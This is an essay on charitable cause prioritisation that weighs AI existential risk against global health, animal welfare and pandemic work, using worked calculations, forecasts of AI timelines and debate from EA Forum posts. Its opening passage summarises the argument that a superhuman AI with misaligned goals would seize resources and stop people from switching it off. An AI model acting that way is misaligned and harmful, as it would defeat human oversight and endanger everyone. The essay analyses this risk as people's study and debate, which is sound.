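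Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are close to certain that if anyone builds an AI far smarter than people with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. They make this argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers train modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and they do not write its goals or know how to read them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a system to end up with goals that only resemble what its makers wanted. An AI pursuing those goals with superhuman ability would have uses for the matter and energy that people live on, and reasons to stop people from switching it off. Humanity could not learn from a first failure because nobody would be left to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to stop the race to build such an AI by treaty. In a passage quoted by a commenter on Alexander's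 blog, Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky called for diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI is a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange.

Nanda reached a lower number through similar steps, but he allowed for more of them to fail, considering each plausible but not certain. He argued that evolution produced human intelligence under severe constraints, so engineers can probably match or exceed it. A system would be dangerous if it was superhuman at important tasks, could plan towards objectives, and understood how gaining power over people would help. He compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, who survive largely because people want them to.

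Critics can question the people who make this argument as well as its steps. Brennan points out that someone who concludes that AI will soon kill everyone is likely to take a job trying to prevent it, while someone who concludes that it will automate software engineering will do something else. A survey of AI safety workers would therefore tend to overrepresent people who think the risk is high. Brennan also suspects groupthink, because a 50 per cent estimate of the risk seems restrained among colleagues who say 99 per cent. Brennan expects AI to have more trouble with physical tasks than with software.

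These are good reasons to lower an estimate, but they will not easily bring it down to one in 10,000. Brennan applied them and still reached 1 per cent, partly because AI developers, unlike the makers of most technologies, say that their product might kill everyone. Dismissing the first premise altogether requires confidence that the steps fail, and doubts about who gives the estimates do not justify that confidence.

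### Whether there is a long future to lose

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the version of the argument that counts future generations. He provisionally accepts that the risk is high and asks what follows if it stays high.

Let *r* be the chance of extinction in each century, and let *v* be the value of each century that humanity survives. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − *r*, through the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then

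*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and that the risk in later centuries stays the same. Every term in the sum contains this century's chance of survival exactly once, so the new total is

*V*′ = *v*(1 − (1 − *f*)*r*) ÷ *r*

Subtracting the first total from the second leaves *v* × *fr* ÷ *r*, which is *f* × *v*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of one century's value, and removing it completely is worth one century's value, however large *r* is.

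If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, the expected value of the future is equal to that of four centuries. Cutting this century's risk to 18 per cent raises that to 4.1. Later centuries add little because humanity will probably not reach them. If a century is worth about as much as the lives of everyone alive today, a given cut in risk is about five times as valuable when future people are counted as when only present people are. Bostrom's figures gave a multiplier in the trillions.

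Longtermists can reply that the risk will fall. Many of them think humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. Let *s* be the lower risk in each later century. Surviving this century is then worth *v* ÷ *s*, and cutting this century's risk, *r*, by a fraction *f* is worth *f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *s*. If this century's risk is 20 per cent and later risk is one in 10,000, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 200 centuries, 2,000 times as much as before.

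So a longtermist has to explain why the danger will fall so far and stay low for so long. AI could be the explanation, because a powerful system that shared human goals might prevent wars, engineered plagues and the building of hostile AI. People who lived around many stars would also be hard to kill all at once. But a world that builds one such system may go on building others, and new technologies may bring new dangers. People who think a catastrophe this century is very likely often think so because they believe humanity handles technology badly, which is also a reason to expect trouble later.

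The derivation also assumes that each century has the same value. If the population doubled every century and the risk stayed at 20 per cent, the expected value of each century would be 1.6 times that of the one before, and the total would grow without levelling off for as long as the doubling lasted. Bostrom's supercluster argument depends on growth of this kind. In *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, a podcast interview with Thorstad, the hosts asked whether estimates of the future population should start from what the universe could hold or from ordinary demographic projections. Demographic projections do not include the settlement of other galaxies, so the estimate depends largely on which method is used.

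None of this affects the version of the argument based on present people. Thorstad's result makes that version more important, because anyone who doubts that risk will fall has to justify AI work mostly by the people it would save this century.

### Whether the case depends on tiny probabilities

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the reward, if God exists, is infinite, so even a small chance that God exists is reason enough to believe. Critics of AI safety often say that its supporters reason the same way, by multiplying a tiny chance of success by an astronomical number of future lives.

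Yudkowsky agrees that such reasoning is bad but denies using it. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he wrote that anyone who plans a life around a one-in-10,000 chance of a huge payoff will almost certainly fail. He thinks AI has a large chance of deciding humanity's fate, and that if the chance were tiny, people should look for something with a larger chance of mattering just as much.

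Yudkowsky's main example comes from the history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard feared that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and Enrico Fermi called it a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10 per cent. Isidor Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Yudkowsky reads this as a story about a bad estimate, not as support for multiplying small chances by large effects, because nothing in the physics of the time made a chain reaction unlikely. He suspects that Fermi would have said 1 per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's answer, and one in 10,000 if he had expected Rabi to object to 1 per cent as well. A rule for ignoring small probabilities is therefore dangerous when people can make up the small probability.

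He had made a related point in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), arguing that when people hear about an enormous payoff, they recognise the pattern of Pascal's argument and infer that the probability must be tiny, although the size of a payoff is not evidence of its probability. Brennan agrees that 10 per cent is an ordinary probability, and so is 1 per cent, about the share of Americans in prison.

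A commenter on Brennan's essay objected that the critics mean the chance that septillions of people will live in the future, not the chance of extinction, which may be 10 per cent. A high risk of extinction makes that future less likely, so the commenter argued that the comparison with Pascal fits better the more pessimistic longtermists are about AI. This is close to Thorstad's argument. It counts against using Bostrom's numbers to show that the slightest cut in risk outweighs everything else, but it doesn't apply to people who count only those alive now.

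Another form of the objection does apply to that person. A donor who gives $5,000 to AI safety, and could have saved one life with it, saves as many lives in expectation if she lowers the chance of extinction by one in 8.2 billion. Like a single voter in a national election, she will almost certainly change nothing, and she will never find out whether she did. Yudkowsky addressed this case in a clarification he added to his essay. In any large project that either succeeds or fails, each dollar gets only a tiny share of the credit, so he judges the project as a whole by whether it has a serious chance of working.

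That answer is convincing if someone can estimate the chance that the whole project succeeds, but a careless guess about that chance leads to a careless guess about the value of every dollar. GiveWell (2011) argued on its blog that donors should not rely on rough expected values alone, and should adjust them according to how well grounded they are. Suppose a donor knows from experience that charities usually do about 1 unit of good per dollar, give or take 1. A careful study then estimates that one charity does 5 units, also give or take 1, while a back-of-the-envelope calculation estimates that another does 100, give or take 100. If all of these uncertainties follow bell curves, combining each estimate with her experience gives about 3 units for the first charity and barely more than 1 for the second, even though the second charity's original estimate was 20 times as high.

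The result depends on the bell curve, which treats a charity 100 times better than average as practically impossible. If such charities are merely rare, a high estimate deserves more weight. The argument about Pascal therefore depends partly on how much charities differ.

### Whether extra work lowers the risk

The people most worried about AI do not necessarily expect the most benefit from extra work on it. Suppose a programme improves humanity's odds of survival by 1 per cent, so that odds of 1 to 1 become 1.01 to 1. Someone who thinks survival and extinction are equally likely would expect the programme to raise the chance of survival by a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at either 99 per cent or 1 per cent would expect a rise of only about a hundredth of a point, so the programme is worth about 25 times as much to the first person.

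The argument is strongest for people with middling estimates of the risk, but pessimism alone does not defeat it. Even an improvement of a hundredth of a percentage point in the odds of survival is worth 820,000 lives, or about $4 billion at $5,000 per life. A pessimist may also doubt that any available programme improves the odds by as much as 1 per cent. In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky treated humanity's survival as very unlikely and urged people to keep improving its odds anyway. MIRI has since moved its main effort from technical research to warning governments and the public, because its leaders do not expect the research to succeed in time. They still think that AI is the most important problem, but they consider many safety projects that others fund nearly worthless.

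Some safety work may also have made things worse. Safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's judgements of its answers, partly to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. It also made chatbots much more useful, which gave companies a better product and more reason to compete. Warnings about AI can backfire as well. MacAskill worried that someone who learns how powerful AI could be may decide to build it faster.

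Possible harm matters a great deal when the expected gain is small. A $100 million programme might have a 60 per cent chance of lowering extinction risk by 10 in a million and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The intended reduction is about four times the break-even figure of 2.4 in a million. Once the possible harm is counted, the expected reduction is only 2 in a million, so the health charity does more expected good.

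Supporters of AI work can answer by choosing projects that are less likely to backfire. Efforts to obtain a treaty, for example, do not give companies better methods for training models. Supporters can also say that some safety research, along with its side effects, would have happened anyway. But those who give the first answer are now defending particular projects rather than AI as a cause. A donor who accepts the general argument and gives to any project labeled AI safety has no guarantee of doing more good than by funding bed nets.

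There is no direct evidence on the size of the effect, because nobody can compare worlds with and without a safety programme the way a trial compares villages with and without nets. Researchers can measure whether a technique makes today's models behave better, but people have to guess how much that changes the chance of disaster. Alexander's confidence that $30 million buys much more than one in a million is such a guess. It may well be right, but the third premise depends more on that guess than on anything researchers have measured.

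### Whether AI keeps its lead

The fourth premise compares AI with every other cause, and its defenders often start from the belief that causes differ greatly in cost-effectiveness. EA Forum's *Distribution of cost-effectiveness* states that some causes are thousands of times more cost-effective than others, and compares a $20 operation that prevents blindness with a $40,000 guide dog.

Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, thinks such claims go too far. He compares charities by what a well-informed person would expect another dollar to do, leaving out lucky accidents and charities that are already fully funded. Among charities that most people would consider potentially important, he expects few to differ in effectiveness by more than hundreds of times. He thinks many probably differ by 10 to 100 times, and those in the same field by less than five.

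His first reason is that every charity has many effects. Suppose charity A does 1,000 units of good through its main work and charity B does 1. A might also do 10 and 40 units of good in two other ways and 20 units of harm in a third, while B does 0.5 and 6.5 units of good and 1 unit of harm. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so A does about 147 times as much good as B, rather than 1,000 times. This argument is especially strong against Bostrom's numbers. Even if the long-term future is what matters, bed nets affect it too, through the people they save and the ideas they spread. AI work could be 10³⁰ times better only if the nets' good and bad effects on the future cancelled out almost exactly.

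People also move between causes. If 5 per cent of the people who join cause W later move to cause X, recruiting for W is worth about 5 per cent as much as recruiting for X, even if W does no good itself. For example, some people who joined effective altruism because of global poverty went on to work on AI. Tomasik adds that an astonishing conclusion is often a sign of a mistake, and that an idea one person finds easily would probably have occurred to someone else.

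Philosophy for Programmers' *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014) replied that indirect effects may multiply a charity's direct impact instead of adding to it. If total impact is direct impact times some factor for indirect effects, and two charities have the same expected factor, then a thousandfold difference in direct impact remains a thousandfold difference in total impact. This works when the factor is unrelated to the size of the direct impact. Saving twice as many lives might plausibly double the indirect effects, such as the work survivors go on to do. The reasoning less obviously applies to a comparison of bed nets with research on AI, because their indirect effects are of different kinds.

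*Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, a statistical analysis posted on the EA Forum, tested a large set of cost-effectiveness estimates for global health programmes against a Pareto distribution, in which a few cases are vastly better than the rest. The estimates fitted it well, but they also fitted a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extreme cases. The analysis also warns that errors in the estimates make extreme cases look more common than they are. The data therefore support large differences between health programmes, but because they cover only health, they don't show whether AI work is ten times or ten thousand times as cost-effective as health work.

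Tomasik guessed that research on controlling advanced AI received about $1 million a year in 2014, so each extra dollar seemed to achieve a great deal. He predicted that if the problem was real, others would notice and each additional dollar would achieve less. In 2017 he wrote that this had largely come true. He still thought the early work had been very valuable, mostly because it persuaded others to join in.

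Under the 80,000 Hours formula, a cause can quickly lose its lead as its funding grows. If each 1 per cent increase in funding solves the same share of a problem, the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total funding. When a field grows from $1 million to $100 million a year, an extra dollar does a hundredth as much good as before. A cause that began 1,000 times better than its rival would still be 10 times better after that growth, but one that began 50 times better would be half as good. New evidence that AI was more dangerous, or would arrive sooner, would raise the returns to work on AI risk again.

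Even if Tomasik is right, a small donor who maximises expected value should still choose a cause with a tenfold lead over the alternatives. But errors can reverse a tenfold lead more easily than a thousandfold one, and a large funder's spending can eliminate it sooner.

AI safety's closest rival may be work on another existential risk, engineered pandemics. Nanda's argument relies on the enormous value of preventing extinction, which is also a reason to work on pandemics. On his minimum figures, AI is ten times as dangerous as pandemics. If the two problems were equally solvable and AI safety received more than ten times as much money, the next dollar would do more good against pandemics. If the risk from AI is actually 20 per cent and the risk from pandemics is still 0.1 per cent, AI safety would have to receive more than two hundred times as much money before pandemics became the better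 use of the next dollar. A donor who puts AI first needs a current estimate of spending on both problems as well as a view about which is more likely to kill everyone.

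## Whether advanced AI would make other work pointless

One claim is that AI work *outweighs* other causes, meaning that it does more good than they do, though they remain as valuable as ever. A stronger claim is that advanced AI will *undercut* other causes by lowering the value of work on them, perhaps to almost nothing. Suppose $1,000 does 100 units of good in AI safety and 10 units in malaria prevention. If AI work only outweighs malaria prevention, the 10 units remain, but they may shrink to 1 if AI is about to end malaria anyway.

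The difference between AI outweighing other work and making it pointless matters most to people who can't move into AI. If work on AI merely does more good than hers, a nurse who runs a clinic in Malawi and would make a poor AI researcher still does the most good she can by running the clinic. If advanced AI would make her work pointless, she may have a reason to stop. The first claim depends on how large the danger from AI is and how much extra work reduces it, and the second depends on when advanced AI arrives and what it does to each problem.

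In July 2025 Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to compare causes, published *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* on the EA Forum. At a conference in the Bay Area they had often heard people in other fields doubt their own projects because of AI, and some potential funders had similar doubts. They leave outweighing aside and respond to three arguments for undercutting.

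### If AI solves the other problems

The title of a May 2025 EA Forum post gives the first argument, *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* If people build an AI far more capable than themselves, and it does what they want, it could wipe out malaria and end factory farming. Work on those problems today would then achieve only what the AI would have achieved later.

Clatterbuck and her co-author first argue that even if AI solves a problem in five years, the five years of results before then are worth having. They also ask how AI would solve problems that have resisted human intelligence. After someone invents a solution, others have to make it practical and reliable and put it to use, which can take new hardware, energy and data. And if an AI obeys human laws that forbid the most efficient solution, somebody still has to campaign to change those laws.

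It also matters whose wishes the AI follows. Most people buy cheap meat, so an AI that served their preferences might make factory farms more profitable and much larger. Only an AI with better morals than its users would set out to abolish them. *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?* (Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues, November 2025) asked EA Forum readers what they would need to know before giving away $20 million. One reader, Kevin Xia, wanted to know the odds that an AI future that is good for people would also be good for other creatures that can feel. For animals, the first argument works only if those odds are very high.

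Research looks easier for AI to take over than campaigning, and the essay partly grants this. But some facts have to be collected on the spot. For example, paying people to count the farmed chickens with sores on their feet may be cheaper than installing sensors in the cages, at least for a while. Ethical limits will also slow experiments on humans. Moral disputes have lasted for millennia among very intelligent people, so a lack of intelligence is probably not the only obstacle to resolving them.

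Clatterbuck and her co-author reply in the essay that the same reasoning would show that "AI will solve AI", which would undercut AI safety as well. This reply proves less than it seems to, because the reasoning assumes an AI that already does what people want, and somebody has to bring that about first. The reply works better against other AI projects, such as planning how governments should handle the economic effects of AI, because a well-behaved AI could help with those.

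### Which problems AI could solve

The essay proposes a rough test for whether a project is "AI-solvable", rather than dismissing whole causes. The first step is to count how many of four kinds of progress the project needs: innovation, cultural change, political or legal change, and economic change. The more of these it needs, and the more independent they are of one another, the less likely AI is to complete the project alone.

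HIV shows why innovation is often not enough. Scientists have produced very effective treatments, but political changes in the United States took away much of the money and infrastructure that delivered them. The essay cites an estimate that this kind of political failure will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

As an invented example, suppose AI has a 90 per cent chance of solving the scientific part of a problem, an 80 per cent chance of solving the economic part, and a 40 per cent chance each for the cultural and political parts. If the parts are independent, a project that needs only the first two has a 72 per cent chance of success, while one that needs all four has about a 12 per cent chance.

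The second step is to ask how good AI is likely to be at each kind of progress. In 2025 Clatterbuck and her co-author were most confident that AI would advance innovation, and they expected economic gains too. They were much less sure that it would push culture and politics in good directions, but conceded that a superintelligent AI might be persuasive enough to change both.

Human effort may still decide the result in causes whose opponents also gain from AI. Meat companies can use it to cut costs and advertise, and authoritarian governments can use it as readily as democratic campaigners can. By contrast, no industry profits from malaria, so new tools for drug discovery should mainly help the people fighting it.

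The last part of the test is how soon a project produces results. A project that produces them within six months is fairly safe from disruption by AI, unlike one that takes fifty years. But some slow projects could become more valuable if they shape values or institutions whose influence AI then multiplies.

The weak point is the assumption that the four kinds of progress are independent. A reader called Michael objected that AI could design efficient ways of making alternative proteins, and that investors could then build many factories at once, perhaps within a couple of years. Clatterbuck agreed that he had found "a really weak plank" in the essay and said the main obstacles were social and legal. She then wondered what would happen if these proteins became far cheaper than meat before people had accepted them, and thought the price might change the culture quite quickly. In that case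 economic success would make cultural progress more likely. If it raised the cultural chance in the invented example from 40 to 80 per cent and the political chance to 60, the project that needs all four kinds of progress would have a 35 per cent chance, about three times the first figure. The test can separate a malaria drug from a constitutional reform, but it is less reliable for projects between those extremes.

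### If AI kills everyone

The second argument starts from the opposite forecast, that a misaligned AI will kill everyone. The dead would include the children whom bed nets saved, so preventing that outcome would be the only thing worth doing for them.

The essay replies that a worldwide nuclear war would also make most of today's work worthless, yet few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing one. Ord estimates that an existential catastrophe from AI is a hundred times as likely as one from nuclear weapons, which is a reason to put more resources into reducing AI risk, but the difference is still one of degree. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, other work keeps its value in the remaining 90 per cent of cases. Some bad futures would also leave people alive under a permanent tyranny or animals in vastly expanded factory farms, which makes work to prevent those futures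 more important.

The risk of extinction therefore reduces the expected value of later benefits by a fraction no larger than the probability of extinction. A 10 per cent chance removes a tenth of that value, and a 50 per cent chance removes half. These reductions are small compared with the tenfold and thousandfold differences that people claim between causes.

People who are nearly certain of extinction can expect to lose almost all the benefits that would have come after it, but not the earlier ones. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, another EA Forum post, considers the options for someone who is at least 99 per cent sure that AI will end in extinction. That person might fund technical research or a worldwide moratorium, or accept death and give to charities that improve welfare now. Those charities look good by comparison because there is hardly any long-term future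 for other gifts to affect.

That last option favours some present-day charities over others. A child who would otherwise live another 60 years gets only 10 of them if everyone dies in 10 years, so saving her life would do a sixth as much good, but treating someone's pain this year would do just as much.

### If everything changes first

Even if AI brings neither paradise nor extinction, it may change costs, laws, politics and people's values so much that today's plans stop making sense. On the third argument, donors should save their money, keep their options open and start again once conditions have stabilised.

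Clatterbuck and her co-author answer that people would nearly always decide better with more information, so the advice to wait applies to every subject to some degree. Some knowledge will probably last. AI may change how poultry companies work without changing whether chickens suffer or what hurts them, and human psychology and moral philosophy may matter even more during the transition. Organisations that pause also lose their experts, who may not be available when work resumes. The laws and systems that AI work deals with will change too, so if unpredictability is a reason to postpone work on poverty, it is also a reason to postpone a good deal of AI research.

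They also argue that if nobody knows whether AI will help or hurt a plan, the possibilities cancel out and the current plan is still the best bet. This is right for a choice between plans to carry out now, but it doesn't show that acting now is better than waiting. For example, suppose two programmes each do 100 units of good in expectation, but AI will raise one to 200 and reduce the other to zero, and nobody can tell which. A donor who funds either today expects 100 units, while one who waits to find out can fund the better programme and get 200.

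The better objection to waiting is that some of the people who need help now will die in the meantime, and the saved money may buy little in a transformed economy. The donor may also wait a long time for a clear answer, because the changes could reach different places over many years.

### The future as a bottleneck

The essay finds the same reasoning behind all three arguments:

1. The arrival of advanced AI is a bottleneck through which the value of the future flows, and other causes have no significant effect of their own.
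2. If so, the only effective thing to do is to make that transition go well.
3. Only direct work on AI, such as safety research, helps it go well.

The argument's conclusion is that only direct work on AI is effective. Clatterbuck and her co-author admit that this wording is too strong, since people can think AI matters most without thinking everything else is useless. They also admit that it is too vague, because "effective" could mean several things.

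They answer the first two premises together. They think AI is more likely to cause many separate changes, spread over time and across countries, than the single event assumed in the bottleneck picture. That event would end either very well, making other work unnecessary, or very badly, making it futile. A study of how to build up healthcare in a poor country, for example, is probably wasted if AI changes everything there next year, but it may do a great deal of good if that takes 20 years. The second premise also loses its force, because if only part of the future's value depends on AI, other work can still affect the rest.

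A prediction by the philosopher Bertrand Russell has been quoted as a warning. In 1951 he wrote that, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen before the end of the century. Human life would end, the population would collapse and survivors would return to barbarism, or a single government would rule the world with a monopoly of the major weapons. None of them happened. Even in warfare and diplomacy, the fields that nuclear weapons changed most, conventional arms, ordinary statecraft and international agreements continued to matter.

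Russell's mistake is only modest evidence about AI, because it is one forecast, chosen because it failed. If the first of his outcomes had come true, nobody would be alive to cite it. AI could also spread into many more parts of life than nuclear weapons, which can't do research or run a company. Russell's forecast does support the essay's limited claim that people should keep some credence in other causes having their own effects on the future.

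The essay makes two objections to the third premise. First, showing that other work is useless would not show that AI work is useful. If the argument is right about how unpredictable the course of AI is, people should also doubt that today's safety projects will steer it, and some of those projects may speed up dangerous AI. Second, other work may help the transition go well. Findings about what animals feel can end up in AI training data. Cooperation between countries on pandemics could help if they ever need to respond jointly to an AI emergency. More speculatively, countries that have enough energy and food may find it easier to cooperate on AI.

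The essay claims only that these contribute to influencing AI, not that they are the best ways to do so. Someone could save the premise by counting animal advocacy as AI work whenever it affects AI, but then the conclusion would no longer be a reason to take money away from animal advocacy.

### Useless, or only worth less

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in a thread collected under *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, thought the essay had answered the wrong argument. He agreed that plenty of other work looks about as valuable as before, but said this hardly matters, because people favour AI mainly because they think it is far more important. Clatterbuck replied that she and her co-author had wanted a manageable question, and that she doubted AI always outweighed other projects. Shah answered that it very plausibly almost always did, and that he saw no strong reason in the essay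 to think otherwise.

Shah is right on this point. According to its notes, the essay does not compare AI projects with others overall. It can remove one reason to focus only on AI, but a donor who thinks AI work outweighs other work can accept the whole essay without changing where they give.

Shah also doubted that AI makes many other projects more valuable. Clatterbuck gave two counterexamples. If some new technology would let AI make factory farming worse, efforts to outlaw that technology become more urgent. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs both knowledge and ingredients. Restricting the ingredients prevents few attacks while few people have the knowledge, but once AI supplies the knowledge, that restriction may be the only barrier left. Her second example is convincing. However, people would identify both projects by thinking about AI, so the examples don't refute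 Shah's view that a project chosen without regard to AI rarely looks much better once AI is taken into account.

Another commenter thought the essay had argued against too extreme a position. On a more moderate view, transformative AI might lower the expected value of other causes by 50 to 90 per cent, which could still justify moving a lot of money. Clatterbuck accepted that the prospect of AI solving a problem could take "chunks" out of a project's value, but she rejected any uniform discount because AI might also make a problem worse or raise the stakes of acting now.

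Whether such a loss should change a donor's choice depends on how much better she thought one option was than the other. Suppose she believed that a campaign for hens did three times as much good per dollar as the best AI project. If the campaign loses 70 per cent of its value, it does only 0.9 times as much good as the AI project, and she should switch. If she believed it did 20 times as much, she should stay with it even after a 90 per cent loss. A donor who already preferred the AI project has no reason to switch.

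Large funders would adjust their giving more gradually. The 80,000 Hours formula assumes that returns fall as funding grows. Under this formula, a funder who supplies all the money for two causes, and would have split $100 million equally between them, should give the second about $33 million if work on it loses half its value, and about $9 million if it loses 90 per cent.

A third commenter worried that reasoning like the essay's would let people make small changes to their existing work, asking whether AI had made it useless instead of whether they could do much more good elsewhere. The commenter also thought it would be surprising if the most important causes were nearly the same whether transformative AI was near or far away. Clatterbuck agreed that this was a risk. She said the essay had not worked out which causes would stay important under short timelines, and that doing so would be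 a good project for the "very near future, of course", if short timelines are correct.

The AI-solvability test makes this mistake easy. Nearly every project has a cultural or political side, so anyone who likes a project can find a reason why AI won't complete it. A project that passes the test may still do some good, but a cause-neutral donor wants to know whether it does more good than the alternatives.

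### What the forecasts for AI change

How much AI undercuts a slow project depends on when advanced AI arrives, and forecasters disagree widely about that. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) collected several forecasts in March and concluded that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. The forecasters each mean something slightly different by advanced AI, so their dates are only roughly comparable.

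| Forecaster | What AI has to do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster | Learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work | 2032 |
| Toby Ord | Be able to take over the world if misaligned, and double the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
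| Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Automate all remote work | 2045 |

Each forecast covers a wider range than these dates suggest. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI soon, yet his 80 per cent range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's runs from 3 to 100 years away. Forecasts also change quickly. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average expected wait for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people, fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. In a July interview, Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*).

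Ord calculated that Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28 per cent chance that AI arrives during the current American presidential term, 35 per cent during the next and 13 per cent during the one after. These figures make it easy to calculate how much of a project's value survives if all its benefits come on a single date and AI destroys either all or half of the value of any benefits that come after it arrives.

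| Benefits arrive in | Chance that AI has come first | Value kept if AI destroys all of it | Value kept if AI destroys half |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 28% | 72% | 86% |
| January 2033 | 63% | 37% | 69% |
| January 2037 | 76% | 24% | 62% |

Even on a forecast with an early median, a loss of 50 to 90 per cent is realistic only for projects that would produce results in the 2030s or later and that AI would make almost worthless. The losses are smaller on Ord's forecast. He sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80 per cent of its value. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. He was writing mainly for people who work on AI, and slow AI projects lose value in the same way as slow poverty projects.

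The argument for waiting depends most on dates. If the effects of advanced AI become clear in 2030, a donor who waits gives up about four years of results, but if that happens in 2045, she gives up nearly twenty. The AI-solvability test depends less on dates, because opponents will have AI whenever it comes. For the outweighing argument, the date affects how urgent AI work is but has little effect on whether the clinic in Malawi still helps its patients.

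Some people think donors should plan for short timelines even if these are not the most likely. A commenter on Ord's essay estimated a 50 per cent chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. They argued that work aimed at an early arrival has more influence, partly because less will have changed by then, and that it transfers well if AI comes later. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends multiplying the probability of each scenario by the good that work could do in it. If AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving early and work does three times as much good in that case, the early scenario scores 0.6 and the later one 0.8, so planning for the later one is slightly better.

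Ord warned in the July interview against treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. For a charity with a twenty-year plan, that means working out which of its results would arrive before 2030 and which of the later ones would still matter in a world changed by AI.

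## What short timelines change for global health, animal welfare and other risks

A charity that follows Ord's advice has to work out when each project's benefits arrive and how advanced AI would affect the later ones. The answers vary more between projects than between causes. Two hypothetical cases, one about a child and one about a flock of hens, show why.

### A child saved from malaria

Suppose a bed net saves a child who would then live another 60 years. If there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in six years, her expected remaining life falls to 54.6 years (90 per cent of 60 plus 10 per cent of 6), so the net loses 9 per cent of its value. If the chance of extinction is 90 per cent, she can expect 11.4 years, and the loss is 81 per cent.

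| Chance that everyone dies in six years | Expected years gained | Loss | Cost per year, at $5,000 per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | None | $83 |
| 10% | 54.6 | 9% | $92 |
| 50% | 33 | 45% | $152 |
| 90% | 11.4 | 81% | $439 |

A 10 per cent chance of extinction within six years raises the cost of saving a year of life by only $9, which is less than the gap between the cheapest and most expensive of GiveWell's top charities.

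*Saving lives near the precipice*, an EA Forum post, points out that donors should ask which charity does the most per dollar, since a charity can stay "effective" while another becomes better. Extinction risk can change the ranking even among health charities. Without that risk, saving a child who would live another 60 years gains 2.4 times as many years of life as saving a 50-year-old who would live another 25. With a 90 per cent chance that everyone dies in six years, the expected gains are 11.4 and 7.9 years, a ratio of only 1.4.

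AI could also lengthen the child's life, and an estimate that counts the risk of extinction should count this possibility too. A commenter on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a 2022 EA Forum post (TAI is transformative AI), suggested that saving a life may become more valuable if the survivor benefits from what AI makes possible. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction in six years, a 10 per cent chance that new medicine lets her live another 120 years, and an 80 per cent chance that she lives the usual 60. Her expected remaining life is then 60.6 years, slightly more than the 60 she would have without AI. The 120 years is a guess, and the medicine would have to reach a village where people still die of malaria.

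The commenter also asked whether AI might have saved the child without the donor's help. That seems unlikely for GiveWell's charities, because they usually spend the money and produce the benefits within a couple of years.

### A cage ban that starts too late

Suppose a campaign persuades a government to ban cages for hens. Farmers get five years to comply, and cages would have gone out of use in year 20 anyway, so the ban should produce 15 years of benefit. If AI transforms farming in year 8, the ban produces only three, and the campaign loses 80 per cent of its value.

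In this example, the ban stops mattering even though nobody dies, perhaps because factories can make egg protein more cheaply than hens can, or because farms have changed so much that its wording no longer covers them. The hens' campaign can fail even if everything goes well for humans, whereas in the child's case AI has to kill people to do damage on this scale.

The next table shows why short timelines are not necessarily bad for animal charities or mild for health charities. It assumes that AI wipes out every project's benefits after year 8.

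| Project | When the benefits arrive | Years that come before year 8 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making farms obey a cage ban that is already law | Years 0 to 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| A new ban that takes effect after one year | Years 1 to 16 | 7 of 15 | 47% |
| A new ban that takes effect after five years | Years 5 to 20 | 3 of 15 | 20% |
| Preventing a bout of malaria this year | Years 0 to 1 | 1 of 1 | 100% |
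| Treating schoolchildren so that they earn more as adults | Years 10 to 50 | 0 of 40 | 0% |

Projects differ widely in value within both animal welfare and global health. A donor who moved money from projects for hens to projects for schoolchildren because of short AI timelines would have made things worse by her own reasoning.

Tristan Cook modeled this distinction in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*. A funder divides money each year between fast interventions, whose benefits all come in the first year, and slow ones, whose benefits are spread out over time. The best split depends on how much more the slow ones do per dollar, how soon AI arrives, and how quickly returns fall as spending on either kind grows. The model also includes a chance that the funder gets a year's warning of AI and can spend all remaining money on fast interventions. A reliable warning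 makes slow projects less risky because the funder can redirect any money not yet spent.

### Wages, growth and the speed of giving

The schoolchildren in the last row represent programmes that give children cheap pills against intestinal worms. The case for these programmes relies heavily on evidence that treated children earn more as adults. GiveWell cuts the value of such future income by 4 per cent for each year of delay. Of that, 1.4 percentage points are for "temporal uncertainty", the chance that a catastrophe, political turmoil or a change in the economy stops the benefits from arriving.

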